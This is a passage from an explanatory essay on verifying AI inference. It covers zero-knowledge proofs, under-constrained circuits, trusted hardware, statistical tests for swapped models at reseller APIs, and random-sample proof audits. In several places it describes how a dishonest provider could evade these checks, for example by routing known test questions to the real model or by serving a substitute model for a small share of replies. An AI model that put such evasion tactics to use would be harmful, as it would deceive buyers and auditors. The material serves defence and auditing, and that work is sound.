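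In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates stress these well-understood areas when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but stress the dangers of the most advanced AI when arguing that it is necessary. This is a fair criticism of the overall case, though not of a proof about a power grid. He also says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when the model no longer matches the world.

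Dickson also points out that someone who receives a safety proof for an online chatbot can't tell whether the proof concerns the system that is answering. Proofs of inference can partly solve this problem. If the owner proves a property of the weights behind a published commitment, and then proves each output against the same commitment, the customer knows that the certified model produced the output. FairProof already combines the two kinds of proof, since it also proves the lender's decision about the applicant. A commitment to weights doesn't solve the problem for a DNA synthesis machine, because inspectors would still have to confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, or trust hardware that reveals tampering.

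## Testing the word "trustless": what still has to be trusted

When cryptographers and blockchain developers call a proof "trustless", they mean that the verifier does not have to trust the prover. This is the soundness guarantee: if a statement is false, then for every prover P* with feasible computing power,

Pr[Verify accepts the proof that P* makes] ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. Nothing in the formula depends on the prover's honesty. It does assume that the verifier runs the right program, that the statement describes the right model, and that the published commitment belongs to that model.

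Lay readers tend to take "trustless" to mean that no trust is left at all, as the ending "-less" suggests. Many texts, including academic ones, encourage this reading. Lagrange promises a foundation for "proving the correctness of AI outputs". *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable computation as a way to prove that an AI agent's "reasoning and actions are correct without trusting any single party", although a valid proof can accompany bad reasoning.

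Tiny error probabilities, such as Sable's one in nine trillion, describe only the mathematics, though they add to the impression that nothing has to be trusted. If the verifier's software has a one in a hundred chance of containing a fault the provider can exploit, the buyer's overall risk is about one in a hundred, and a smaller error probability in the proof would not reduce it.

### Six things to check

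The table lists what a buyer or auditor still depends on, starting with the proof itself and moving outwards.

| What has to hold | Document or test that would settle it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints describe the intended model | An audit of the code that generates them; tests with deliberately falsified intermediate values | The verifier accepts an output that the model never produced |
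| The proof system and the verifier's code are sound | A published security proof; an audit of the exact version in use; a second, independent verifier | False proofs can pass for any model |
| The commitment is the one an auditor approved | An audit report that prints the commitment; for public weights, a recomputation | Valid proofs about the wrong model |
| The buyer knows who can replace the verifier or its keys | A list of those people, the notice they must give, and a hash of the current version | "Verified" still appears after someone has changed what the program checks |
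| The provider serves the integer model that it proves | A contract term; test results for the integer version; proofs for replies the buyer picks afterwards | The provider can't prove some replies and blames rounding |
| Inputs come from where they are said to come from | Data signed by its source; a comparison with the customer's own records | A correct computation on invented data |

### Missing constraints

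A proof establishes only what its constraints require. Suppose a further step divides the toy model's output of 26 by 10 and drops the remainder. Finite-field arithmetic has no such division, so the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 26 = 10q + r and that r lies between 0 and 9. Only q = 2 and r = 6 satisfy both conditions. If the developer forgets the range check on r, then q = 1 and r = 16 also pass, as do q = 0 and r = 26. The prover could then produce a valid proof for whichever quotient it preferred.

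Engineers call such a circuit under-constrained. An over-constrained circuit rejects some correct computations. *zkFuzz* (2025) presents a tool for finding both faults. It classes under-constraint as a failure of soundness and over-constraint as a failure of completeness.

In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined circuits from two zkML frameworks, ezkl and zkml, which both handle division in roughly this way. The circuits had up to 25.3 million constraints, far too many to read, so an auditor has to read the templates that generate them. Because the frameworks reuse the same templates hundreds of times across a network's layers, one mistake in a template can recur throughout the model.

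Developers also have a reason to remove constraints. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, up to 48.7 per cent of a circuit's constraints were redundant checks, and removing such checks cut proving time by up to 72.8 per cent. But developers can easily remove too many. Suppose x + y = 10 and the circuit checks that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either check is redundant, because the sum and the other check imply it. If a developer removes both, x could be 1,000 and y could be −990.

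Xue and colleagues' tool removes a check only when the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, so the smaller circuit is as strict as the original. If the original lacked a needed constraint, the smaller one lacks it too. A claim that an optimisation "preserves soundness" therefore does not establish that the original circuit was sound.

### How often proof software fails

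The survey *SoK* (2024), short for "systematization of knowledge", analysed 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, the family of short proofs that includes zkSNARKs. Most were in the circuits, usually because of missing constraints. The survey's main source was 107 security audits, 75 of which (70 per cent) reported critical or high-impact faults specific to SNARKs. This doesn't mean that 70 per cent of deployed systems are broken, because developers commission audits to find and fix faults.

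The survey reported no publicly disclosed malicious attacks related to SNARKs at the time, but Xue and colleagues write that missing constraints in deployed systems have since let attackers forge transactions and bypass verification entirely.

Recent testing has concentrated on zkVMs, programs that can prove the execution of ordinary software without requiring its developers to write constraints themselves. *Arguzz* (2025) reports 11 previously unknown faults in three regularly audited zkVMs. Three were soundness faults, including a missing constraint in RISC Zero that earned a $50,000 reward. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (November 2026) reports 14 more faults in production zkVMs that protect billions of dollars. The maintainers confirmed and patched all 14 before the paper appeared.

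These counts show that serious faults can survive audits, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many faults the testers missed. They also come from software that proves blockchain transactions and general programs, so faults in zkML libraries could be more or less common.

Long use is weak evidence of soundness, and the methods behind *Arguzz*'s results explain why. *Arguzz* found the eight completeness faults by comparing runs that should agree. It found the three soundness faults by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting the computation and checking whether the verifier still accepts the proof. Honest users never do this. They notice when a valid proof fails, but a missing constraint causes them no trouble. A company that has checked ten million honest proofs without a problem has therefore learned little about whether its verifier would reject a dishonest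 one.

A fault might also stay hidden longer in AI than in finance. A forged proof on a blockchain can leave an account short of money, whereas a customer using a language model receives a plausible reply and a proof that passes. Xue and colleagues note that the verifier sees only the proof.

Other faults lie outside the circuit. *zkFuzz* does not look for weaknesses in the proof system itself, such as Frozen Heart, a fault caused by an insecure implementation of the Fiat–Shamir transform. That transform is safe only if the hash covers everything the prover should have fixed beforehand. Errors in the proof system's software affect every model that uses it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* gives the example of a bug, in one step of a widely used test on polynomials, that "silently invalidates every proof a zkVM produces". (The company sells formal verification,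 but the technical point is sound.) *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) deals with compilers, which translate a program into the instructions that a zkVM proves. If the compiler translates the program incorrectly, the proof can be valid for a program that the developer did not write.

One audit is therefore rarely enough. Kudelski Security, a company that reviews such systems, says an assessment has to cover the protocol, its implementation, the chosen parameters and the third-party software it uses. Kudelski also mentions that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited EZKL's code. A buyer who is told a system has been audited should ask for the report, check that it covers the version now in use, and find out which faults the developers fixed.

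### Keys, commitments and inputs

Many verifiers use a verification key, a piece of data derived from the circuit, to determine which statement they check. Anyone who can replace the key can make even a verifier with no bugs check a different statement. The weakest arrangement is a green tick on the provider's own website, where the provider both makes the proof and reports the result. A customer who downloads the verifier and records its hash can at least detect a change.

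If the verifier runs on a blockchain, an administrator may be able to upgrade it. Removing that power would not necessarily be safer, because somebody has to replace the verifier if researchers find a missing constraint. A reasonable compromise is to let the administrator stop the verifier immediately but replace it only after a public notice period. Some proof systems also depend on a setup ceremony, in which at least one participant must have destroyed secret numbers that could be used to forge proofs.

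The audit report should print the commitment itself, since a model's name can refer to several sets of weights. It should also state whether the auditor tested the integer version of the model that the provider's proofs cover.

Whether people can check the input depends on who supplies it. Someone who typed a question can compare it with the one in the proved statement. A loan applicant usually can't, because the lender assembles the file. The lender could use data signed by a credit bureau and have the circuit check the signature. Allen and colleagues point out that such arrangements can show that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. If the bureau has confused two people with the same name, the lender can still produce a valid proof for a refusal based on the wrong person's debts.

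### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

FlashProve's developers tried to reduce the trust that its software requires. Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped build the system, and according to Constantin, the team worried that Claude's choices could be hard to audit. They therefore stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

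As Pogorelec explains, the team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also released two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. They proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

A buyer could use the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for disputes or expensive decisions. A forged proof that exploited a bug in the C++ verifier would then also have to pass the Lean verifier, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

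The paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs are still three separate descriptions of the system, and Anthropic does not promise that they agree. The link between the paper and the Lean protocol depends on people reading the Lean statements, which the team supplies an interactive visualiser for. If a theorem omitted a condition, such as the router having chosen the right experts, the kernel would still accept a correct proof of it. The link between the Lean verifier and the C++ one depends on tests, which can't include every proof an attacker might construct.

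No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters less to the buyer than to the provider. Soundness holds against every prover, including a faulty one, so an error in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. But zero knowledge depends on the prover following the protocol, for example by using fresh random numbers, so a faulty prover could leak the provider's weights.

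In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct, which develops a zkVM called SP1, made formal statements easier to review by having Claude set out each theorem in English beside its Lean version. The verification also exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. Succinct had called one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning it leaks nothing, when it was only statistically zero-knowledge, meaning any leak is negligible.

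SP1 also shows that "formally verified" can describe a partial proof. The Ethereum Foundation compared Succinct's announcement about SP1 with the published Lean files. It found that the proofs established soundness for only some of the virtual machine's instructions and relied on four axioms and further assumptions. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. If an axiom contradicts the rest of the system, anything can be proved from it, including false claims about security. A reviewer therefore needs to see the list of axioms as well as the theorem.

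The gap between FlashProve's proofs and its running code looks possible to close. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate working cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a mathematical specification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

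Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, come closest to supplying what FlashProve lacks. They proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its reference implementation. Lean's kernel checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves that the proofs rely on.

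As proofs become easier to produce, the reviewer's work shifts towards the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, so it does not by itself show that the code is correct. For FlashProve, somebody independent of Anthropic should read the Lean statements, and somebody should prove that the C++ verifier follows them. Until then, it would be accurate to call FlashProve a "formally verified protocol" but not a "formally verified system".

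### Trusted hardware

Companies also sell trusted execution environments as "verifiable AI". To a buyer, these can look like cryptographic proof systems, because both produce a certificate that a program can check. In Xia and colleagues' formal model, "proofs" include cryptographic proofs, signed hardware reports and the evidence people submit to challenge a result.

Unlike a proof of inference, a TEE's certificate is a hash of the loaded program, which the processor computes and signs with a key that only the chip should hold. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The customer still has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip correctly and that nobody has extracted the key.

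In October 2025, the academic paper TEE.fail showed how to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure processors by intercepting a server's memory traffic with equipment costing under $1,000. In some cases, the extracted keys included those used to sign attestation reports.

The attack requires physical access to the machine. This is reassuring if the customer fears an outside hacker, but less so if the customer fears the provider, which may own the machine. In that case, the customer also needs evidence about who can enter the data centre. With a proof of inference, the provider's access to its own servers doesn't weaken soundness, because the customer can run the verifier elsewhere.

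TEEs have advantages for buyers. Their low overhead would let a provider protect every reply. A TEE can run the ordinary floating-point model, with random choices and a safety filter, which avoids the mismatch between the proved and served versions. It can also hide the customer's prompt from the provider. FlashProve hides the weights from the customer, but the provider still reads the prompt.

Most of the checks in the table apply to TEEs too. The approved hash has to belong to the right program, somebody decides when it changes, and a false input gives a false result. A TEE may well be the better choice for a company that wants to keep its prompts private from a cloud provider with good physical security. Two rival states would have more reason to prefer a proof.

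### Is "trust-minimised" better?

Some developers say "trust-minimised" instead of "trustless". The usual defence is that proofs reduce the trust required but don't eliminate it. Xia and colleagues similarly treat "minimality of trust" as a matter of degree when they compare proofs, TEEs and schemes that rely on challenges.

The defence is right that proofs reduce the need for trust. Without them, a customer has to trust the provider again with every reply, and a dishonest provider can switch models by changing a setting. A customer who receives proofs relies instead on a circuit, a verifier and a commitment that stay the same across many replies, so one careful review can serve all of the provider's customers. To cheat, the provider would have to find a flaw in the software, get a false commitment accepted or tamper with the inputs, all of which are harder than changing a setting.

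But the customer can end up depending on more people than before, including programmers, auditors and whoever holds the upgrade keys. These people may also be less independent than they look. If one company writes the verifier, publishes the commitment and chooses the auditor, the customer is still mostly trusting that company. Anthropic would face this objection if it offered FlashProve proofs for its own models. Publishing the code helps, because outsiders can review the verifier or write another one.

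"Trust-minimised" is also too vague to test. It leaves out what the product is compared with, and sellers of proofs and of TEEs can both use it while asking customers to trust entirely different things. "Minimised" even suggests that the trust required can't be reduced further, but verifying FlashProve's running code would reduce it.

"Trustless" is accurate as a comparison with an ordinary hosted model, and it becomes useful when the provider names what the buyer still has to trust. A provider could write, "You don't have to take our word for which model answered, but you do have to rely on version 2.1 of the verifier and on the commitment printed in its audit report." A buyer can then ask for the verifier and the report and check who wrote them.

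## Detecting a swapped model

Proofs of inference are most useful when a buyer wants to know whether the advertised model generated a reply. Such a proof can directly show which model was run, and a buyer who sees only text has little other evidence. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators have a similar problem because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves.

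### Substitution among resellers

OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. They don't sell it in every country, and some researchers can't afford it, so resellers called shadow APIs offer access instead. These resellers advertise the official models by name but don't document where they send the prompts.

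*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 such services through the published code of research projects. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review at a conference or journal. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time the study was written up.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three of the services, testing eight models on each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions to a model and compares its replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. A third service charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for "GPT-4o-mini", but the replies looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small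 public model.

The researchers also ran LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, and it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 24 results, so they are unlikely to explain all eleven failures.

Individual matches are more doubtful. In two of the eleven cases, the fingerprint matched a more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), which a seller has little reason to supply. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, much closer than expected for a model with 9 billion weights. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent only some prompts to the small model. Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which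 model is running, and they don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test. They also used the official APIs as the baseline, so the audit cannot show whether official providers swap models.

The audit tested Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 83.82 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three shadow APIs. A swapped model probably doesn't explain the drop, because all three endpoints had fingerprints that matched Gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers suspect that the services ran the right model but switched off its reasoning or cut it short to save money. If so, a proof that covered only the weights would have passed despite the drop in accuracy.

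### One name, two models

A developer can also submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported that it ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation and released a different version for developers to download. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

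Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so this was not a secret swap, but LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. If LMArena had published the commitment for the entry next to its score, anyone could have computed the commitment for the downloadable weights and seen that the two did not match. Proofs for a sample of the replies would then have shown that voters were judging the model with the published commitment. The mismatch alone would not have shown how much the two versions differed, because changing a single weight also changes the commitment.

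### What each check requires

Proofs are only one way to look for a swapped model, and often not the easiest. The table compares the main methods.

| Check | Access needed | What it can detect | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on replies | Ordinary requests, plus the claimed model's weights or a trusted source of its replies | A different model behind a large enough share of the replies | Nobody at the service under test |
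| Log-probabilities | The probability the model gave each token, plus the claimed model's weights | Different models and versions, and often lower precision | The provider, by releasing the probabilities |
| Watermark in reasoning summaries | The summaries and an auditor's secret key | A different model writing the summaries | The provider, by enrolling its models in advance |
| Trusted execution environment | A signed hardware report and the hash of the approved program | Any change to the code or weights that the hash covers | The provider and the chip's manufacturer |
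| Rerunning | The weights, the full input, the settings and the random seed | Any change larger than normal rounding differences | The provider, and the model's owner if the weights are secret |
| Proof of inference | The commitment, the input, the reply and the proof | Any reply that the committed model did not produce | The provider, by making the proof |

### Tests on the text alone

A customer can run a statistical test without the provider's help, so these tests are the natural first step. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well the methods available at the time worked against a provider that tries to avoid detection.

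Asking a model for its name was the weakest test. A provider can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", and most models will then give that name. Earlier research had trained classifiers to recognise a model's style, with about 98 per cent accuracy in telling unrelated models apart and 80 per cent for models of different sizes in one family. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to tell a model from a compressed copy of itself, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Benchmark scores barely differed either, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.17 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.84 per cent. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

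A more sophisticated method, model equality testing, compares a batch of replies from the service with a batch from the real model to estimate whether both could have come from the same source. When the provider used a compressed copy of the model for only a fifth of the replies, this test also did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider through an ordinary API.

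Newer tests have weakened that conclusion without overturning it. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the fact that honest providers differ too. They choose their own settings for randomness, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own instructions, and all of this changes the text. These choices tend to shift a whole batch of replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that the real model would have been unlikely to write. The test has four steps:

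1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, then runs the claimed model over each reply to see how probable it finds every token.
2. Each reply gets a score z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise.
3. The auditor adjusts one temperature setting for the whole batch until the scores centre on zero, which absorbs most of the honest differences.
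4. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than honest replies would produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, the service fails.

Suppose the tokens of one reply have a total surprise of 130, and the expected total under the model is 100 with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75, so the reply counts as atypical. One such reply doesn't prove the model was swapped, but a dozen in a batch of 200 would be suspicious.

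An audit costs less than 16 US cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. When a provider swapped 10 per cent of its replies, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, with a median of 99 per cent. Two older methods, including model equality testing, detected none of the 10 per cent swaps in the settings where the researchers compared them. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. At that rate, a customer who audited an honest provider every month would wrongly accuse it about once every 14 or 15 months.

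The test can miss replies from an older release of the same size, which is a serious weakness because a provider might have left that release running after an upgrade. When a provider claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but took 10 per cent of its replies from the previous release, as served on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. When the share rose to 25 per cent, the test detected the swap 7 per cent of the time with 200 requests.

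*API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out GPT-5 and other closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) replaces the weights with stored replies from an endpoint that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own API. It uses five test prompts and 250 requests to the reseller, and reports high detection rates across all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models when every reply comes from the substitute model. This suits the shadow-API problem, but it can't help a customer who distrusts the developer, because the developer would be supplying the reference replies.

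A swapped model is also difficult to distinguish from a changed setting. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model in 78 per cent of trials and a small change of temperature in only 8 per cent. But it also flagged the same model in 61 per cent of trials when the provider changed the reasoning effort. A customer may want to know about that change too, but it is not a model swap, and a seller accused of fraud could cite the 61 per cent figure in defence.

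Anthropic's introduction to FlashProve calls judging a model from its output alone "unreliable". That is fair if the buyer needs certainty about a single reply, but 200 prompts and a few minutes of computing may be enough to decide whether to keep using a cheap reseller. However, a provider could train a substitute to imitate the real model, and a test on text becomes weaker as the imitation improves.

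### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can make a swapped model easier to detect by releasing log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. They are very sensitive to the model's weights, and Cai and colleagues considered them the strongest software evidence available in 2025. They also vary slightly with hardware and software, so an auditor has to allow a tolerance. Four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed released none in March 2025, and a provider with something to hide can stop releasing them.

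Another method deliberately puts evidence into the text. Several reasoning models show customers a short summary of their reasoning beside the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor assigns each enrolled model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary to test whether the claimed model wrote it. The method detects swaps between model families and sizes with few false alarms, and the auditor doesn't need access to the provider's servers afterwards. But it verifies only the summary, so a provider could pass the check by writing the answer with a cheaper model and the summary with the advertised one.

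Trusted execution environments also cover the answer, and they slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model on one H100 with and without the protection, and found that it reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests at a time and by 15 per cent with one. The main obstacle is that customers can't get this protection from the largest services. Google and Amazon sell protected machines, but Ansari found that their model APIs do not run inference inside them in a way the customer can check. Ansari also found that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service, but thinks providers could adapt existing infrastructure within two to three years if a regulator required it.

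An auditor can check for a swapped model by rerunning a request, but an exact comparison of the outputs often fails. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with random sampling switched off, and none of the services ever exactly matched the researchers' own run of the same model. An auditor therefore has to either accept small differences, as TOPLOC does when it compares fingerprints of the model's activations, or closely reproduce the provider's hardware and software.

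When the weights are public, the customer can check the reply during the conversation. *Maverick* (2026), a system that shares its name with Meta's model, lets a customer's computer hand the large matrix multiplications to a server and verify the results. Such checks usually rely on a random combination of the matrix's rows. Suppose the weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct product is (17, 39). Before the session, the customer picks secret numbers, say 2 and 7, and combines the rows of W into (2 × 1 + 7 × 3, 2 × 2 + 7 × 4) = (23, 32). Multiplying this by the input gives 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 = 307. The customer then combines the server's answer using the same secret numbers, and the correct answer gives the same total, 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 = 307. If the server had returned (17, 40), the total would have been 314 and the check would have failed.

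With realistic numbers, a server that doesn't know the secret has almost no chance of passing with a wrong product. For a Llama 4 model whose weights take about 400 GB, the customer stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. For public models, this mostly answers the objection that cryptographic checks add too much overhead. It doesn't help with closed models, because the owner would have to reveal intermediate results to the customer and let someone else prepare the stored data.

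*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reduce the overhead. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, and the verifier asks to see a few entries chosen at random. This takes less computation than proving every step, but a small alteration is more likely to go undetected.

Of the methods in the table, only a full proof of inference gives a near-certain answer about a single reply from a closed model without relying on special hardware. Generating the proof takes a lot of computation, so a provider would normally prove only some of its replies.

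### Proving a random sample

The provider must not know which replies it will have to prove until it has sent them all. Otherwise it could run the real model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. A workable procedure has three steps:

1. At the end of each day, the provider publishes a hash that fixes its log of prompts and replies. Customers can check that their own conversations are in the log.
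2. An auditor draws entries from the log, using random numbers that nobody could have known earlier.
3. The provider proves the chosen replies. A missing proof counts as a failure, whatever the excuse.

The first step matters because a dishonest provider could otherwise leave the swapped replies out of the log. If the provider has swapped a share s of the replies and the auditor checks n of them, the probability of catching at least one is

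1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the replies are swapped, 59 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of replies swapped and the confidence required, and hardly at all on the total number of replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random audits of language models, makes the same observation.

The last column of the next table assumes that a service sends a million replies a day and that proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving it, the overhead Pogorelec reports for FlashProve.

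| Share of replies swapped | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one | Added GPU time if spread over a million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 0.2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 0.4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 2 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 22 per cent |

A provider that promises to prove a fixed percentage of its traffic can spend far more than it needs to. At the same overhead, proving 1 per cent of replies adds about 72 per cent to GPU time, and proving 0.1 per cent adds about 7 per cent. For a service with a million replies a day, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 proofs, enough to catch a provider that swaps just 0.3 per cent of its replies with a probability of 95 per cent. (The increase should be smaller for a service that writes long replies.)

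Unlike tests on text, the 29 proof checks in the first row work equally well whether the substitute is a tiny model or last year's release of the same one, which is the case where *API-TAIL* failed. If all 59 checks in the second row pass, the buyer can conclude only that the provider probably swapped fewer than 5 per cent of the replies, and any unchecked reply could still be one of those. Someone contesting a refused loan should therefore ask for a proof of that decision, because a random audit may not have checked it.

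Sampling also gives weaker protection to small customers. A provider could serve most people honestly and cheat one customer who accounts for 0.1 per cent of its traffic. Checking a sample of 59 replies from the whole service would detect this only about 6 per cent of the time. A customer with 200 requests a month would need proofs for 59 of them to be 95 per cent sure of detecting a swap that affects 5 per cent of its traffic. Those proofs would take about 21 times the GPU time of serving all 200 requests. An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling separately from groups of customers, but each group then needs its own 59 checks.

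The formula assumes that every swapped reply fails its check and every honest one passes, but neither is guaranteed. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a check that detects only 1 per cent of bad replies. If a tenth of the replies are bad, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 29 if the check were perfect.

False failures are a bigger problem for the provider. If rounding makes 1 per cent of honest replies impossible to prove, an honest provider has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least one of 59 checks. If the provider won't serve exactly the version it committed to, the contract can allow a stated number of failures and require a larger sample to compensate.

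The auditor must also be able to request a proof of any reply. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so a provider could serve short requests honestly and swap the model for long ones. Sampling only the provable replies would not reveal the swap. A certificate based on proofs of a random sample should therefore specify which requests were eligible and what share of the traffic they made up.

### What a proof of model identity leaves open

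None of this works unless the provider takes part, and a provider that cheats will probably decline. The shadow APIs could not make proofs for GPT-5 because they don't have its weights. OpenAI could, and a reseller could pass those proofs on to customers, who could check each one against OpenAI's published commitment without trusting the reseller. Until developers offer such proofs, customers can't infer anything about a reseller's honesty from a missing proof.

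Trusted hardware at the reseller cannot prove which model the vendor ran. Some routing services, which forward each prompt to one of many models, run their software in a protected environment and issue signed reports about it. Sacra's *Verifiable AI Routers Cannot Prove Execution*, a note from a company-research site, discusses one called EigenCloud. The report can show that the router ran approved code, chose a named vendor and recorded the reply. But it covers only the router's own machine, so the vendor could still answer with a different version of the model. A buyer who reads "attested" on a router's website should ask whether the attestation also covers the computer that ran the model.

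A commitment also binds a model's weights, not its brand name. Developers may update a model without changing its name, so customers need a public register that lists each name with its commitments and when each applied. Even then, a developer that keeps its weights secret could sell a compressed model under the name of its best one from the first day, and all the proofs would be valid. Gong and colleagues also found in 2026 that a valid proof doesn't show that a secret model does as much computation as its declared size suggests.

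A provider can run the right weights and still not deliver the service a buyer requested, as the MedQA result suggests. At two of the shadow APIs, requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which generates reasoning before its answer, produced replies like those of DeepSeek-Chat, which does not. If a developer offers both modes from a single set of weights, a proof about the weights cannot show which mode was used. Song designed the looser FlashProve-Next to cover hidden prompts and reasoning budgets without revealing them. A buyer who pays extra for reasoning should ask the provider to prove the reasoning setting too.

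## Testing the word "auditable": evaluating a model that stays secret

Proof that the approved model produced a reply is of little use unless somebody had good reason to approve that model. The job of an audit is to find out whether they did. Sellers of cryptographic proofs often say that their products make AI "auditable", but strictly the word means only that an audit is possible. A buyer should ask who has audited the model, which version they tested and what they found.

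### What an audit needs

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an audit as a structured process that compares an organisation's past or present behaviour with a standard set in advance. The standard can be a technical specification, a law or a list of voluntary principles. For an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model, an audit needs four things:

- a question, such as whether the model decides at least 95 per cent of claims correctly
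- access to the model, or something that can replace access
- evidence, in this case the model's decisions on a set of test claims
- a judge who doesn't depend on the insurer, and who decides which answers are correct and whether 95 per cent is enough

A proof lets the auditor get a score without seeing the weights, and gives evidence that the insurer didn't invent the score. Someone other than the insurer still has to choose the question and the judge, because an insurer that chose both could pick an easy question and attach a valid proof to the answer.

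Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the questions to a student who peeked at the exam. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's ordinary API shows them to the company and has to rely on its promise not to keep them.

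### The order of the steps

A confidential evaluation of the insurer's model could run as follows:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of claims that customers filed after that date, and independent assessors decide each one.
3. The insurer runs the committed model on the sample and proves how many of its decisions match the assessors' decisions.
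4. The auditor checks the proof and publishes the score next to the commitment, with the source and size of the sample.
5. When a customer later disputes a decision, the insurer proves that it came from the model behind the same commitment.

The insurer has to commit to the model before the test claims are sampled. Otherwise it could look at the claims and build a model to suit them. Using claims filed after the commitment also ensures that the model wasn't trained on them.

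The last step is to check that later outputs come from the audited model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which any user or auditor can challenge the provider over a particular output. The provider fails the challenge if it can't produce a proof with the matching commitment.

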